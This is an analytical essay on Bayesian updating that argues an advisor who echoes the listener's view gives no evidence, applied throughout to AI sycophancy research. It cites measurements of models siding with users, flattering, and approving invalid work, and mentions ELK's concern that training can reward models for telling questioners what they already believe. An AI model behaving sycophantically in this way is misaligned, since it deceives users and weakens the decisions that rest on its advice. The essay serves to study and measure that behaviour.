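# Why an advisor who always agrees conveys no information

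## Advice as evidence: the ideas the argument needs

People ask for advice when they have to judge something and suspect that someone else knows more about it. Most already have a view, and many state it when they ask. Philosophers and economists who study advice treat the answer as evidence, which should change the asker's view by an amount that depends on how the advisor comes to give one answer rather than another.

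A founder is deciding whether to launch a product she has developed, and she is 70% confident that it will cover its costs. She tells an advisor this, and he replies, "I agree." How confident should she be now?

The founder is the listener, and the state is the fact she wants to know, which here is whether the product will cover its costs. H is the claim that it will. Her prior is her probability for H before she hears the reply, 70%, and her posterior is her probability afterwards. The verdict is the part of the reply that takes a side on H. A reply usually contains other things too, such as encouragement or facts about the market.

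The last term is the reporting policy, the rule by which an advisor turns his evidence and his knowledge of the listener into a report. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) treat this policy as an AI company's choice. They point out that the company cannot weigh each query as it arrives, but can decide during training how its model turns what it has learned into what it tells the user. Human advisors also have reporting policies, though few could state them. One consultant reads the accounts and reports whatever she concludes. Her colleague reads the same accounts but leaves out any doubt he thinks is small, so his agreement conveys less information than hers.

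### Updating on a verdict

The rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out several equivalent versions, of which the odds form suits advice best. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability that H is false, so 70% is odds of 7 to 3. The likelihood ratio of a report is how probable the report is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. Then:

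posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing R for the report,

P(H | R) / P(not-H | R) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not-H)]

The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | R) equals P(H) × P(R | H) / P(R), and the same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(R), so the listener doesn't need to work out how likely the report was overall.

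Suppose the founder's advisor is honest, is right 80% of the time, and is not influenced by her opinion. He tells her the product will cover its costs with probability 0.8 if it will and 0.2 if it will not. The likelihood ratio of his "I agree" is therefore 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This raises her odds from 7:3 to 28:3, which is a probability of 28/31, or about 90%.

If he had disagreed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and her odds would have dropped to 7 to 12, a probability of about 37%. His disagreement would lower her probability by 33 points, while his agreement raises it by only 20. Because she already thinks H is likely, she expects him to agree (with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62) and learns less when he does.

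A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the listener's probability for H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The ratio depends on two rates. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the likelihood ratio of a positive test is the rate of positives among the sick divided by the rate among the healthy. If a test comes out positive for 95% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, the ratio is barely above 1, and a doctor who thought a patient 70% likely to be sick should move only to 71% after a positive result. Similarly, the founder needs to know how often her advisor backs bad products as well as how often he backs good ones.

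The founder has to supply both numbers from what she believes about the advisor, because the words "I agree" don't contain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that evidence often bears on a hypothesis only together with auxiliary claims, for instance about how a measuring device produces its readings. Here the advisor is the measuring device, and the auxiliary claim concerns his reporting policy. If the founder believes that he is right 60% of the time, she should use a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which gives a posterior of 78%. If she is mistaken about his policy, her posterior can be badly off even when her arithmetic is correct.

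### When one report is more informative than another

How useful an advisor's accuracy is depends on the decision the advice informs. Suppose the founder will launch if she thinks H more likely than not. An advisor who is right 60% of the time cannot change her decision, because she ends at 78% if he agrees and 61% if he disagrees. An advisor who is right 80% of the time can stop her by disagreeing. But if a failed launch would ruin her, she might insist on 75% confidence, and then even the 60% advisor's verdict determines whether she launches.

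The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare signals that does not depend on any one decision. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines one signal as at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision maker can expect to do at least as well with it, whatever is at stake. The theorem, which goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), shows that this is equivalent to being able to produce the less informative signal by adding random noise to the more informative one. Suppose a messenger carries the 80% advisor's verdict to the founder and reverses it at random one time in three. The verdict she receives is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, which is 60%. Anyone who has the 80% advisor could match the 60% advisor by using a die to decide when to reverse the verdict, so the founder can expect to do at least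 as well with the better advisor.

Many pairs of advisors cannot be ranked this way. A severe advisor might back half of the products that will cover their costs and none of those that will not. A generous one might back all of the products that will cover their costs and half of the rest. The severe advisor's approval shows that a product will cover its costs, and the generous advisor's rejection shows that it will not, but neither advisor's verdicts can be reproduced by adding noise to the other's. The founder's choice between them should depend on what she already believes and which mistake would be worse for her.

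Where a single number is wanted, the usual choice is mutual information, the average reduction in the listener's uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took it over from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability p is

U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. It equals 1 bit at 50%, falls to 0 at certainty, and is 0.881 bits at the founder's 70%. Mutual information is her uncertainty before the report minus her average uncertainty after it, with each possible report weighted by how likely she is to hear it. If the 80% advisor agrees, her uncertainty falls to 0.459 bits. If he disagrees, it rises to 0.949, because 37% is closer to a coin toss than 70% is. Weighted by 0.62 and 0.38, these average 0.645 bits, so his verdict is worth 0.236 bits to her. It is the average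 that counts: good advice can leave a listener less sure than she was.

The same calculation for all four advisors, starting each time from 70%, gives:

| Advisor | Posterior if he backs the product | Posterior if he does not | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 90% | 37% | 0.236 bits |
| Right 60% of the time | 78% | 61% | 0.024 bits |
| Severe: backs half the good products, no bad ones | 100% | 54% | 0.234 bits |
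| Generous: backs all the good products, half the bad | 82% | 0% | 0.310 bits |

Going from 60% to 80% accuracy multiplies the information almost tenfold. The last two rows depend on the founder's prior. With a prior of 30%, the severe and the generous advisor would swap figures. Lindley's measure uses the prior, so it can rank any two advisors for a particular listener. Blackwell's comparison puts one advisor above another only if that order holds for every listener, so it often gives no ranking.

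### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is moving a verdict closer to the listener's view than the advisor's evidence warrants. Cheng and Reshidi define this precisely for numerical answers. In their model, the user and the AI start from the same prior, and the AI then receives evidence and combines it with the prior to form a best estimate. An answer is sycophantic if it lies closer to the user's prior than that estimate does, and exaggerated if it lies farther away. Suppose the founder expects to sell 1,000 units a month, and her advisor, after studying the market and taking her expectation into account, estimates 600. He is being sycophantic if he tells her 800 and exaggerating his disagreement if he tells her 400.

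So agreement is not in itself sycophantic. An advisor who studies the market, arrives at 1,000 and tells her 1,000 has done nothing wrong. He may also be right to shift toward her view after hearing it, since she may have spoken to customers he has never met. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, designed a test for language models that takes this into account. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a prediction from an unnamed third party, and with the same prediction from the user. Any opinion may deserve some weight as evidence, so they look for the extra shift that appears only when the prediction is the user's own. The control is good but imperfect, because a user may know more than an unnamed stranger.

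Whether the evidence supports a claim is also a separate question from whether the claim is true, since credible evidence is sometimes misleading and a baseless claim is sometimes correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes sycophancy on factual questions as giving a user's assertion more weight than its support justifies, judged by the support available when the model answers. If the advisor drops a well-founded doubt because the founder sounds sure of herself, he is being sycophantic even if the product then sells.

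The definition also leaves out motive. In ordinary English, a sycophant praises the powerful insincerely and for gain. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, follow recent practice and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because researchers can seldom observe intent.

AI assistants tend to side with their users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 language models from 17 companies opening messages in which a user leaned one way on a decision. Every model, on average, agreed with the user and raised more considerations for that leaning than against it. Rulers and clients have always had to wonder how far to trust an agreeable advisor, but ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, so one company's reporting policy can now shape the advice that all of them hear.

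### Tone, facts and verdict

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom called it a significant problem. But when these experts rated 24 specific behaviours, they disagreed so much that the statistical reliability of any one expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreement also affects test results. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives up a factual answer when the user objects, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice.

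An advisor can adapt the tone of a reply, its selection of facts, or its verdict to the listener, and can change any one without changing the others. Suppose the founder's advisor answers: "You've clearly thought hard about this. Pre-orders are strong, and your early customers keep coming back. I agree, it will cover its costs." The opening compliment is tone. The advisor selected the pre-orders and returning customers from a longer list of facts, which may include a rival's recent price cut. The last sentence is the verdict.

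Conlon and Schwardmann measured a chatbot's arguments, agreement and flattery separately. For 30 decisions, they listed 201 considerations that a chatbot might raise, noted which ones it did raise, and had its agreement and flattery rated on two nine-point scales. One decision was how many dull counting tasks to do for pay. A chatbot could mention the good hourly wage as a reason to do more, the boredom as a reason to do fewer, or both, whether or not it agreed with the user's plan. They observe that an AI can flatter without agreeing, and can agree while giving more arguments against than for. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separated agreement from tone by giving the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and style, and varying only how they responded to a participant's views.

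Sycophancy as defined above concerns the verdict rather than warmth, and the surveyed experts mostly made a similar distinction. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated open agreement with a user's position 1.13 on average. They rated deference that a model conveyed only through things like tone or softened feedback close to neutral, at 0.14.

An advisor can also support a client's view through his choice of facts. The experts scored indirect support for a user's position, such as selective evidence, at 1.20, about the same as open agreement, and the founder has reason to treat the two alike. Every fact her advisor mentions may be true, and he may never commit himself on H, but a list of only good news works much like a verdict. As before, how she should read it depends on his reporting policy. His silence about a rival's price cut is evidence that there was none, with its own likelihood ratio,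 if he would have told her about any cut he knew of, but not if he leaves out such news whenever a client sounds hopeful.

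## Why a report that follows the listener's view carries no evidence

Cheng and Reshidi open their paper with two conversations in which people ask an AI assistant about intermittent fasting. One person has heard that science supports it, and the other suspects that it is a fad. The assistant starts both replies with "You're right", then tells the first that the evidence is encouraging and the second that the case looks weak.

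Suppose the assistant does this on every question: it works out which way the user leans and takes her side. An advisor with this reporting policy is a pure echo. The argument that his verdict gives the listener no evidence runs as follows:

1. The verdict depends only on the listener's view.
2. The listener already knows her view.
3. So, given what she knows, she is as likely to hear this verdict if H is false as she is if H is true.
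4. So the likelihood ratio of the verdict is 1, and her posterior equals her prior.

In symbols, with V for the listener's view and R for the report, premise 1 gives

P(R | H, V) = P(R | V) = P(R | not-H, V)

and premise 2 allows her to use these probabilities, in which V is fixed, rather than averages over all the views she might have held. Dividing the first by the last gives 1. The founder who was 70% confident stays at odds of 7 to 3. The advisor may also toss coins or have moods, and the result still holds as long as these have nothing to do with whether the product will cover its costs.

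It matters that V is fixed. If the founder is a good judge of products, an advisor who echoes her will back good products more often than bad ones, and someone who looked only at his verdicts would find that they tend to be true. But they tend to be true only because her opinions do, and she has already taken her own opinion into account.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved a more general result while asking whether a layperson should side with the larger group of experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X be the fact that the guru believes H, and Y the fact that a certain follower does. The likelihood ratio of the two together is

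[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)]

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second bracket is 1/1 and the follower adds no evidence. Goldman then considers a follower who adopts the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, but equally often whether H is true or false. The bracket is then 0.8/0.8 or 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The same argument applies to the founder and her advisor. His agreement supports H only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong.

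### What an echo is worth to a decision

Evidence is useful to the founder because it might change what she does. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, among them a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. It rests on an inequality:

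Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is the average payoff of act j when the evidence is k, multiplied by the probability of k. On the left, the decision maker sees the evidence and picks the best act for each result, while on the right she must pick one act for all results. She can always match the right-hand side by ignoring the evidence, and she expects to do strictly better unless the same act is best whatever the result. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, notes that the gain is also zero if she is already certain what the result will be. A founder who consults an advisor who always agrees is certain that he will agree, and she would launch without asking him.

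Suppose a successful launch earns her $100,000, a failed one loses her $100,000, and staying out earns nothing. Without advice, she believes the product has a 70% chance of success, so she launches and expects 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $100,000 = $40,000. If she follows an impartial advisor who is right 80% of the time, she launches a good product with probability 0.56 and a bad one with probability 0.06, and expects $50,000. His advice is therefore worth up to $10,000 to her. With an advisor who always agrees with her, she still expects $40,000, so she would lose money by paying him any fee.

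Good's theorem assumes that she interprets the evidence correctly. If she mistakes the advisor who always agrees for the impartial one, his agreement will raise her confidence to 90%. A founder who needed 75% confidence to launch would then go ahead when she should have held back.

### An advisor who pleases some of the time

Most real assistants fall somewhere between an impartial advisor and one that only repeats the user's view. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. It covers 349 claims, with 32 prompts for each that range from sceptical to credulous, and excludes prompts that offer new evidence. Other models judged how confident in the claim each prompt and reply sounded. A score of 0 means the reply's confidence does not move with the user's, and 100 means it moves as far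 as the user's, measured in log-odds. Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the user assigned a task that took a view of the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70.

A simple model of such an advisor has two parameters. With probability α, the pleasing rate, he sides with the listener whatever his evidence suggests. Otherwise he reports his evidence, which is right with probability q. The simulated chatbot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) works this way, except that it replies with facts instead of verdicts. Chandra and colleagues use 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude figure for the pleasing rate, taken from SycEval's tests of earlier models. That is only a rough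 guide to α, because SycEval tests how models respond to objections. The Pander Score doesn't estimate α either, since it measures how far replies move, not how often a model sides with the user whatever the evidence.

Suppose the listener leans toward H. If H is true, the advisor agrees either because he is pleasing her, with probability α, or because he is reporting correct evidence, with probability (1 − α)q. If H is false, he agrees because he is pleasing her or because his evidence is wrong. The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore

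[α + (1 − α)q] / [α + (1 − α)(1 − q)]

He disagrees only when he is reporting his evidence, so the likelihood ratio of disagreement is

[(1 − α)(1 − q)] / [(1 − α)q] = (1 − q) / q

As long as the pleasing rate α is below 1, it cancels out of the likelihood ratio for the advisor's disagreement. His disagreement therefore counts q/(1 − q) to 1 against H, the same as it would from an advisor who never tried to please. At α = 1 he never disagrees, so the listener never gets this evidence.

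For an advisor whose evidence is right 80% of the time, the formulas give:

| Pleasing rate α | Likelihood ratio of "I agree" | Founder's posterior after "I agree" | Chance that he disagrees with the founder | Information, with even priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 90% | 38% | 0.28 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 78% | 19% | 0.09 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 71% | 4% | 0.015 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 0% | 0 bits |

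The last column assumes a listener who gives H a 50% probability but has told the advisor that she leans toward it. With the founder's probability of 70%, the figures are slightly lower, starting from the 0.236 bits calculated earlier.

Agreement loses most of its value as evidence well before the advisor agrees every time. When an honest advisor is right 80% of the time, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If he instead pleases the listener half the time, the ratio falls to 1.5, the same as for an honest advisor who is right only 60% of the time. Greater expertise does not help much. Even if his evidence were never wrong (q = 1), the ratio would be 1/α, which is 2 when he pleases half the time.

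An advisor's rate of agreement does not determine how informative he is. The advisor with α = 0.5 agrees with the founder 81% of the time, but he disagrees 40% of the time when she is wrong and 10% of the time when she is right. Goldman's 80% follower agrees about as often and tells her nothing, because he is no more likely to disagree when she is wrong than when she is right.

### Why disagreement keeps its weight

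After a disagreement, the founder's probability falls to 37% at every pleasing rate below 1, so sycophancy weakens only the evidence from agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why a listener cannot expect evidence to move her, on average, in a particular direction. Her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she is to reach them, must average to her prior.

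With an honest advisor, the founder's confidence has a 62% chance of rising by 20.3 points and a 38% chance of falling by 33.2. Multiplying each chance by the size of its change gives 12.6 both times. If the advisor agrees just to please her half the time and is honest otherwise, her confidence has an 81% chance of rising by 7.8 points and a 19% chance of falling by 33.2, and both products are 6.3. They halve because his agreement raises her confidence less and his disagreement is rarer. When he does disagree, her confidence falls as far as it would with an honest advisor, so a founder who hears "I don't think so" from a known flatterer should take it as seriously as she would from anyone else with the same evidence.

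Language models that grade other models' work show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. At those rates, a judge is about 1.3 times as likely to accept a valid comment as an invalid one (0.96/0.75), and about 6 times as likely to reject an invalid comment as a valid one (0.25/0.04). Since 92.5% of the comments were valid, a judge's approval should raise the probability that a comment is valid from 92.5% to 94%, and a rejection should lower it to 66%.

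Jain and colleagues used the asymmetry by discarding any comment that at least four of the 14 judges rejected. This rule caught 31% of the invalid comments, while a majority vote caught 19%. The judges were models ranging from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were judging other models' output rather than a user's opinion. The results therefore show a general readiness to approve, not sycophancy as such, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

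Disagreement can even be stronger evidence if the advisor does not choose at random when to please. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies an idea from the political scientist Randall Calvert to foreign policy: when an advisor known to favour a policy unexpectedly recommends against it, he alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral advisor cannot.

Suppose the founder's advisor makes two independent checks, each right 80% of the time, and sides with her unless both go against her. The probability that both do is 0.04 if the product is good and 0.64 if it is bad, so his disagreement is 16-to-1 evidence that the product is bad and lowers her confidence that it is good from 70% to 13%. If an impartial advisor made the same checks and tossed a coin when they conflicted, his disagreement would be only 4-to-1 evidence. However, the biased advisor's agreement is weaker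 evidence than the impartial advisor's, at 2.7 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

### Contrarians and eavesdroppers

The same argument applies to an advisor who always opposes the founder. His "no" depends only on her view, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. If he opposes her only some of the time and otherwise reports his evidence, his objections are weak evidence, while his agreement keeps its full weight. By contrast, an advisor who always reports the opposite of what his evidence supports is fully informative if the founder knows he does this, because she can reverse his verdict.

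A verdict can be independent of the listener's view and still carry no information. An advisor who predicts failure for every product, whoever brings it to him, is no more useful than one who always agrees. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs might score well on their measure while failing to respond to new evidence. A score near 0 shows that a model's verdicts do not follow the user's, but they may not follow the facts either.

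Premise 2, that the listener knows her own view, fails for anyone who overhears the reply. For example, an investor might give a product a 50% chance of covering its costs and know that its founder is right three times in four, but not know what she thinks of this product. If her echo tells him that it will cover its costs, he has learned her opinion at second hand and should move to 75%. If she then tells him the same thing herself, he should stay at 75%. Counting both reports would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, though only one person has formed a judgement. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which gain no credibility when more people repeat them uncritically.

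If the founder finds an old reply from an advisor who always agrees with her, and has forgotten what she asked him, she can learn from it what she used to think. That may be worth knowing if she knew more about the market then.

An advisor who always agrees with a founder is only as accurate as she is. If she is right 90% of the time, so is he, which makes him more accurate than an honest advisor who is right 80% of the time. Yet only the honest advisor can tell her anything new. If she is 90% confident and treats the advisor who always agrees as a separate source with 90% accuracy, she will end up at odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%, without having learned anything.

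### What a record of agreement can show

Goldman thinks an advisor's past successes may be the best evidence a layperson can get about his expertise. Someone who cannot assess a prediction of an eclipse today can still see on the day whether the astronomer was right. The founder can likewise find out whether each product covered its costs. But suppose she was right about all ten of her past products, and her advisor agreed with her each time. His record would be the same whether he was an expert who never errs or merely echoed her. An expert's record would differ from an echo's only if it included a product that she was wrong about.

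The record is slightly more informative when the advisor is fallible. If the founder is right, an honest advisor with 80% accuracy agrees with probability 0.8 and an echo always agrees, so an agreement favours the echo by 1.25 to 1. If she is wrong, the honest advisor agrees with probability 0.2, so an agreement favours the echo by 5 to 1. A single disagreement about any product rules out a pure echo.

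Researchers who test AI models for sycophancy therefore need cases where the user is wrong. In its sycophancy data, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs true and false versions of more than 70,000 facts and gives the assistant the same reply to both, for example that the user is "absolutely right". Whether that reply counts as sycophantic depends only on whether the user's claim is true.

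*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses simple arithmetic. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 6, the paper classifies this as genuine agreement. That label is reasonable for a single answer, but a model that only repeated the user's answers would also receive it every time the user was right.

When a model repeats a user's mistake, it may be deferring to the user, or it may not know the right answer. To separate the two, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are reordered. Its sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion from a user changes the model's answer.

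Such tests use questions whose answers the tester already knows, whereas people ask for advice about things they don't know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about whether the diamond is safe. Its trainers can reward correct answers only in situations simple enough for them to understand. They might end up with a system that answers perfectly in all of those situations but does not answer honestly when a thief has tampered with the camera in a way no human could detect. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on questions the human gets right rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for telling the questioner what he thinks is true.

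A listener who doesn't know the answer can still learn something about an advisor's reporting policy by asking twice and leaning a different way each time. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two leanings must be wrong, even if she can't tell which, so an advisor who supports both is following her. The simulated users of Chandra and colleagues learn in a similar way. They voice an opinion in every round, sometimes for H and sometimes against it, and those who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic estimate its pleasing rate from how closely its replies follow their opinions. On average, their estimates are roughly right. When the rate is high, they discount what the chatbot tells them, and their confidence in H stays near its initial 50%.

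### Facts in an agreeable reply

Although the advisor's verdict carries no evidence, the rest of the reply may. Suppose the founder's advisor answers, "I agree. A retailer with forty shops has just asked for your price list." She could have predicted the agreement, so it doesn't change her probability that the product will cover its costs, but she couldn't have predicted the request. If such requests are twice as common for products that go on to cover their costs as for those that don't, and she would have heard about this one whether or not it supported her view, the news has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her probability from 70% to 82%.

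Goldman distinguishes accepting a conclusion because an expert's performance suggests that he is competent from accepting it because one can see that his premises are true and support it. The founder can check some of her advisor's facts by telephoning the retailer. If she can't check a fact, she has to rely on the advisor, and if he always agrees with her and is willing to invent facts, she learns no more from his evidence than from his verdict. True facts can also mislead her if he picks them to suit her, a problem that Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse for chatbots in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. The wording of a verdict may still be informative. Botas and colleagues describe an employee who is almost certain that a deal will fail and tells his hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". A boss who knows how this employee sounds when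 he expects success could learn a good deal from the difference. Advisors who answer with numbers can shade them in a similar way, which Conlon and Schwardmann model as a lean toward the user.

In the fasting conversations, the assistant told the enthusiast that studies had found benefits for weight management, and told the sceptic that studies had found no clear advantage over ordinary calorie restriction. Both findings can be true, since fasting may work about as well as other diets. If the assistant described the studies accurately, someone who read both replies could learn this from them and disregard the "You're right" in each.

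## Independence does not mean ignoring what the listener knows

A founder who wants an advisor with a mind of his own should still expect his verdicts to correlate with her opinions, because two people who are both good at judging products will often agree. Suppose half of all products cover their costs, the founder is right 75% of the time, the advisor is right 80% of the time, and neither influences the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If his verdict R were statistically independent of her opinion V, so that P(R | V) = P(R), they would agree only half the time. When his accuracy doesn't depend on whether she is right, his verdicts can be statistically independent of her opinions only if he is right half the time.

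What she needs is independence given the state. The advisor's verdict R is independent of her view V in this sense if

P(R | H, V) = P(R | H) and P(R | not-H, V) = P(R | not-H)

Among products that will cover their costs, an independent advisor backs the same share of those the listener believes in as of those she doubts. The same is true among products that will not cover their costs. His verdicts still tend to match her opinions, but only because both tend to match the facts.

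Under this condition, she can multiply likelihood ratios. If her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 and his agreement has one of 4 to 1, together they give 12 to 1, which takes her from even odds to 92%. A verdict that isn't fully independent can still be informative. The advisor who pleases her half the time backs good products more often when she likes them, but his agreement still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1.

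Independence can also fail without any sycophancy. Suppose the founder and the advisor both based their opinions on the same market report, which is right 80% of the time. He has never heard her view, but when the report is wrong, they are both wrong. If she counts their opinions as separate evidence, she gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the report justifies only 4 to 1, or 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion and argue that the right one depends on how people interact and form their opinions, including what evidence they share. So the founder should ask what her advisor has read as well as whether he is following her. The same problem arises with an AI assistant trained on the articles she has read.

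### When the listener's opinion is evidence

A serious objection to asking an advisor for independence at all is that the founder may know things he does not. He may therefore be right to move toward her view, and his estimate would often be worse if he refused.

The objection is correct about what the advisor should believe. The trouble starts when he reports that belief and she takes it for news. Suppose both begin at even odds. Her evidence favours H by 3 to 1, which puts her at 75%. His counts against H by 2 to 1, which would put him at 33% if he had nothing else. She tells him what she knows, and he combines the two:

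1/1 × 3/1 × 1/2 = 3/2

He reports 60%, which is the right answer for both of them. But if she treats his 60% as an independent finding, she multiplies her own odds by 3/2:

3/1 × 3/2 = 9/2

She ended up about 82% confident because she counted her own evidence twice. The advisor's bad news should have lowered her confidence from 75% to 60%, but she became more confident, even though he told her exactly what he believed.

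Consulting more people makes the error worse. Suppose her odds on H are 3 to 1 and she tells three advisors what she knows. Each has separate evidence that counts 2 to 1 against H, so each reports 60%. If she multiplies her odds by the odds from all three reports, she reaches about 10 to 1, or 91%. The correct odds are 3 × 1/8, or 3 to 8, which is 27%.

A bare verdict is less informative than a number here. Suppose the advisor says only whether he thinks H is more likely than not, and his evidence always counts 2 to 1 for or against H. If it favours H, the combined odds are 6 to 1, and if it counts against H, they are 3 to 2. Either way he thinks H is more likely than not, so he says "I agree." He is honest and gives her evidence the weight it deserves, but she learns nothing from him unless she asks for his reasons or a number.

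### Reporting separately or reporting the total

One remedy is for the advisor to report only what his own evidence adds, by saying, "What I found is twice as likely if the product is going to fail." The founder then multiplies her 3 to 1 odds of success by 1/2 and gets 60%. Salamon and Rayhawk recommend this in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* and give an example with a coin. Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that the coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times. Jane gets five heads and concludes that the coin is biased with probability 65%, while James gets four heads and concludes 39%. Jane's flips favour bias by about 7.5 to 1 and James's by about 2.5 to 1, so together they favour it by about 19 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, that gives 83%, which is higher than either person's estimate and than the 52% many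 people would get by averaging the two.

Salamon and Rayhawk warn that the ratios must come from independent evidence. If Jane and James had watched the same five flips, they should count those flips only once. Sometimes one person's evidence also changes the meaning of the other's. Suppose the advisor finds that the product sold slowly in a trial, and the founder knows that the shops had run out of stock. Taken alone, his finding is 2 to 1 evidence against H, but it is almost no evidence once he learns about the shortage. Multiplying their separate ratios would give the wrong answer, so somebody has to consider all the evidence together.

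The other remedy is for the advisor to include the founder's evidence in his estimate and say so: "60%, including what you've told me." She should then replace her figure with his instead of combining the two. This spares her the arithmetic, but she has to trust him to have weighed her evidence correctly. If he is too polite and counts it as 6 to 1, he will report odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, which is the figure she started with. She will conclude that his research found nothing, when it counted against her.

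He can avoid this by giving both figures: "On my research alone I'd say 33%, but with what you've told me I'd say 60%." She can then see how much weight he gave her evidence, and object if it was too much or too little.

### BASIL: comparing a model with its own probabilities

Researchers who test language models have to deal with the same objection, since a model that moves toward a user may be learning from her or merely deferring to her. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues ask a model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs and check whether its conclusion follows from them. One of their examples concerns Anna, who skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away. The model states how likely it is that this was moral. It then considers a piece of evidence E, that Anna supports three children and cannot take more days off work, and states how likely E is if her action was moral and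 if it was not. These answers imply a posterior:

P*(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

Say a model gives a claim a 50% probability, and gives E a 60% probability if the claim is true and a 30% probability if it is false. By Bayes' rule, it should raise the claim's probability to 67% once it learns E. BASIL asks the model for that probability directly when the prompt includes no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. The questions cover moral judgements, how conversations will end and whether behaviour is socially acceptable.

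They measure the extra shift toward the user in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. They tested small models and models from earlier generations. When each model gave a single answer per question, the results were as follows, with the last column converting each shift into its effect on an estimate of 50%:

| Model | Extra shift toward the user (log-odds) | An estimate of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
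| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.069 | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.075 | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.201 | 55% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.351 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.624 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 1.163 | 76% |

In the third-party control condition, a stranger's opinion moved GPT-4o mini by 0.323. The user's opinion moved it by 0.398, only 0.075 more. Without this control, the whole 0.398 would have looked like sycophancy.

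Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion brought a model closer to the posterior implied by its own numbers. Siding with the user generally increased the error if the model had already moved too far on the evidence. It usually reduced the error if the model had moved too little, though the researchers regard this as being right for the wrong reason. For GPT-4o mini, the change was about 10 percentage points in each direction.

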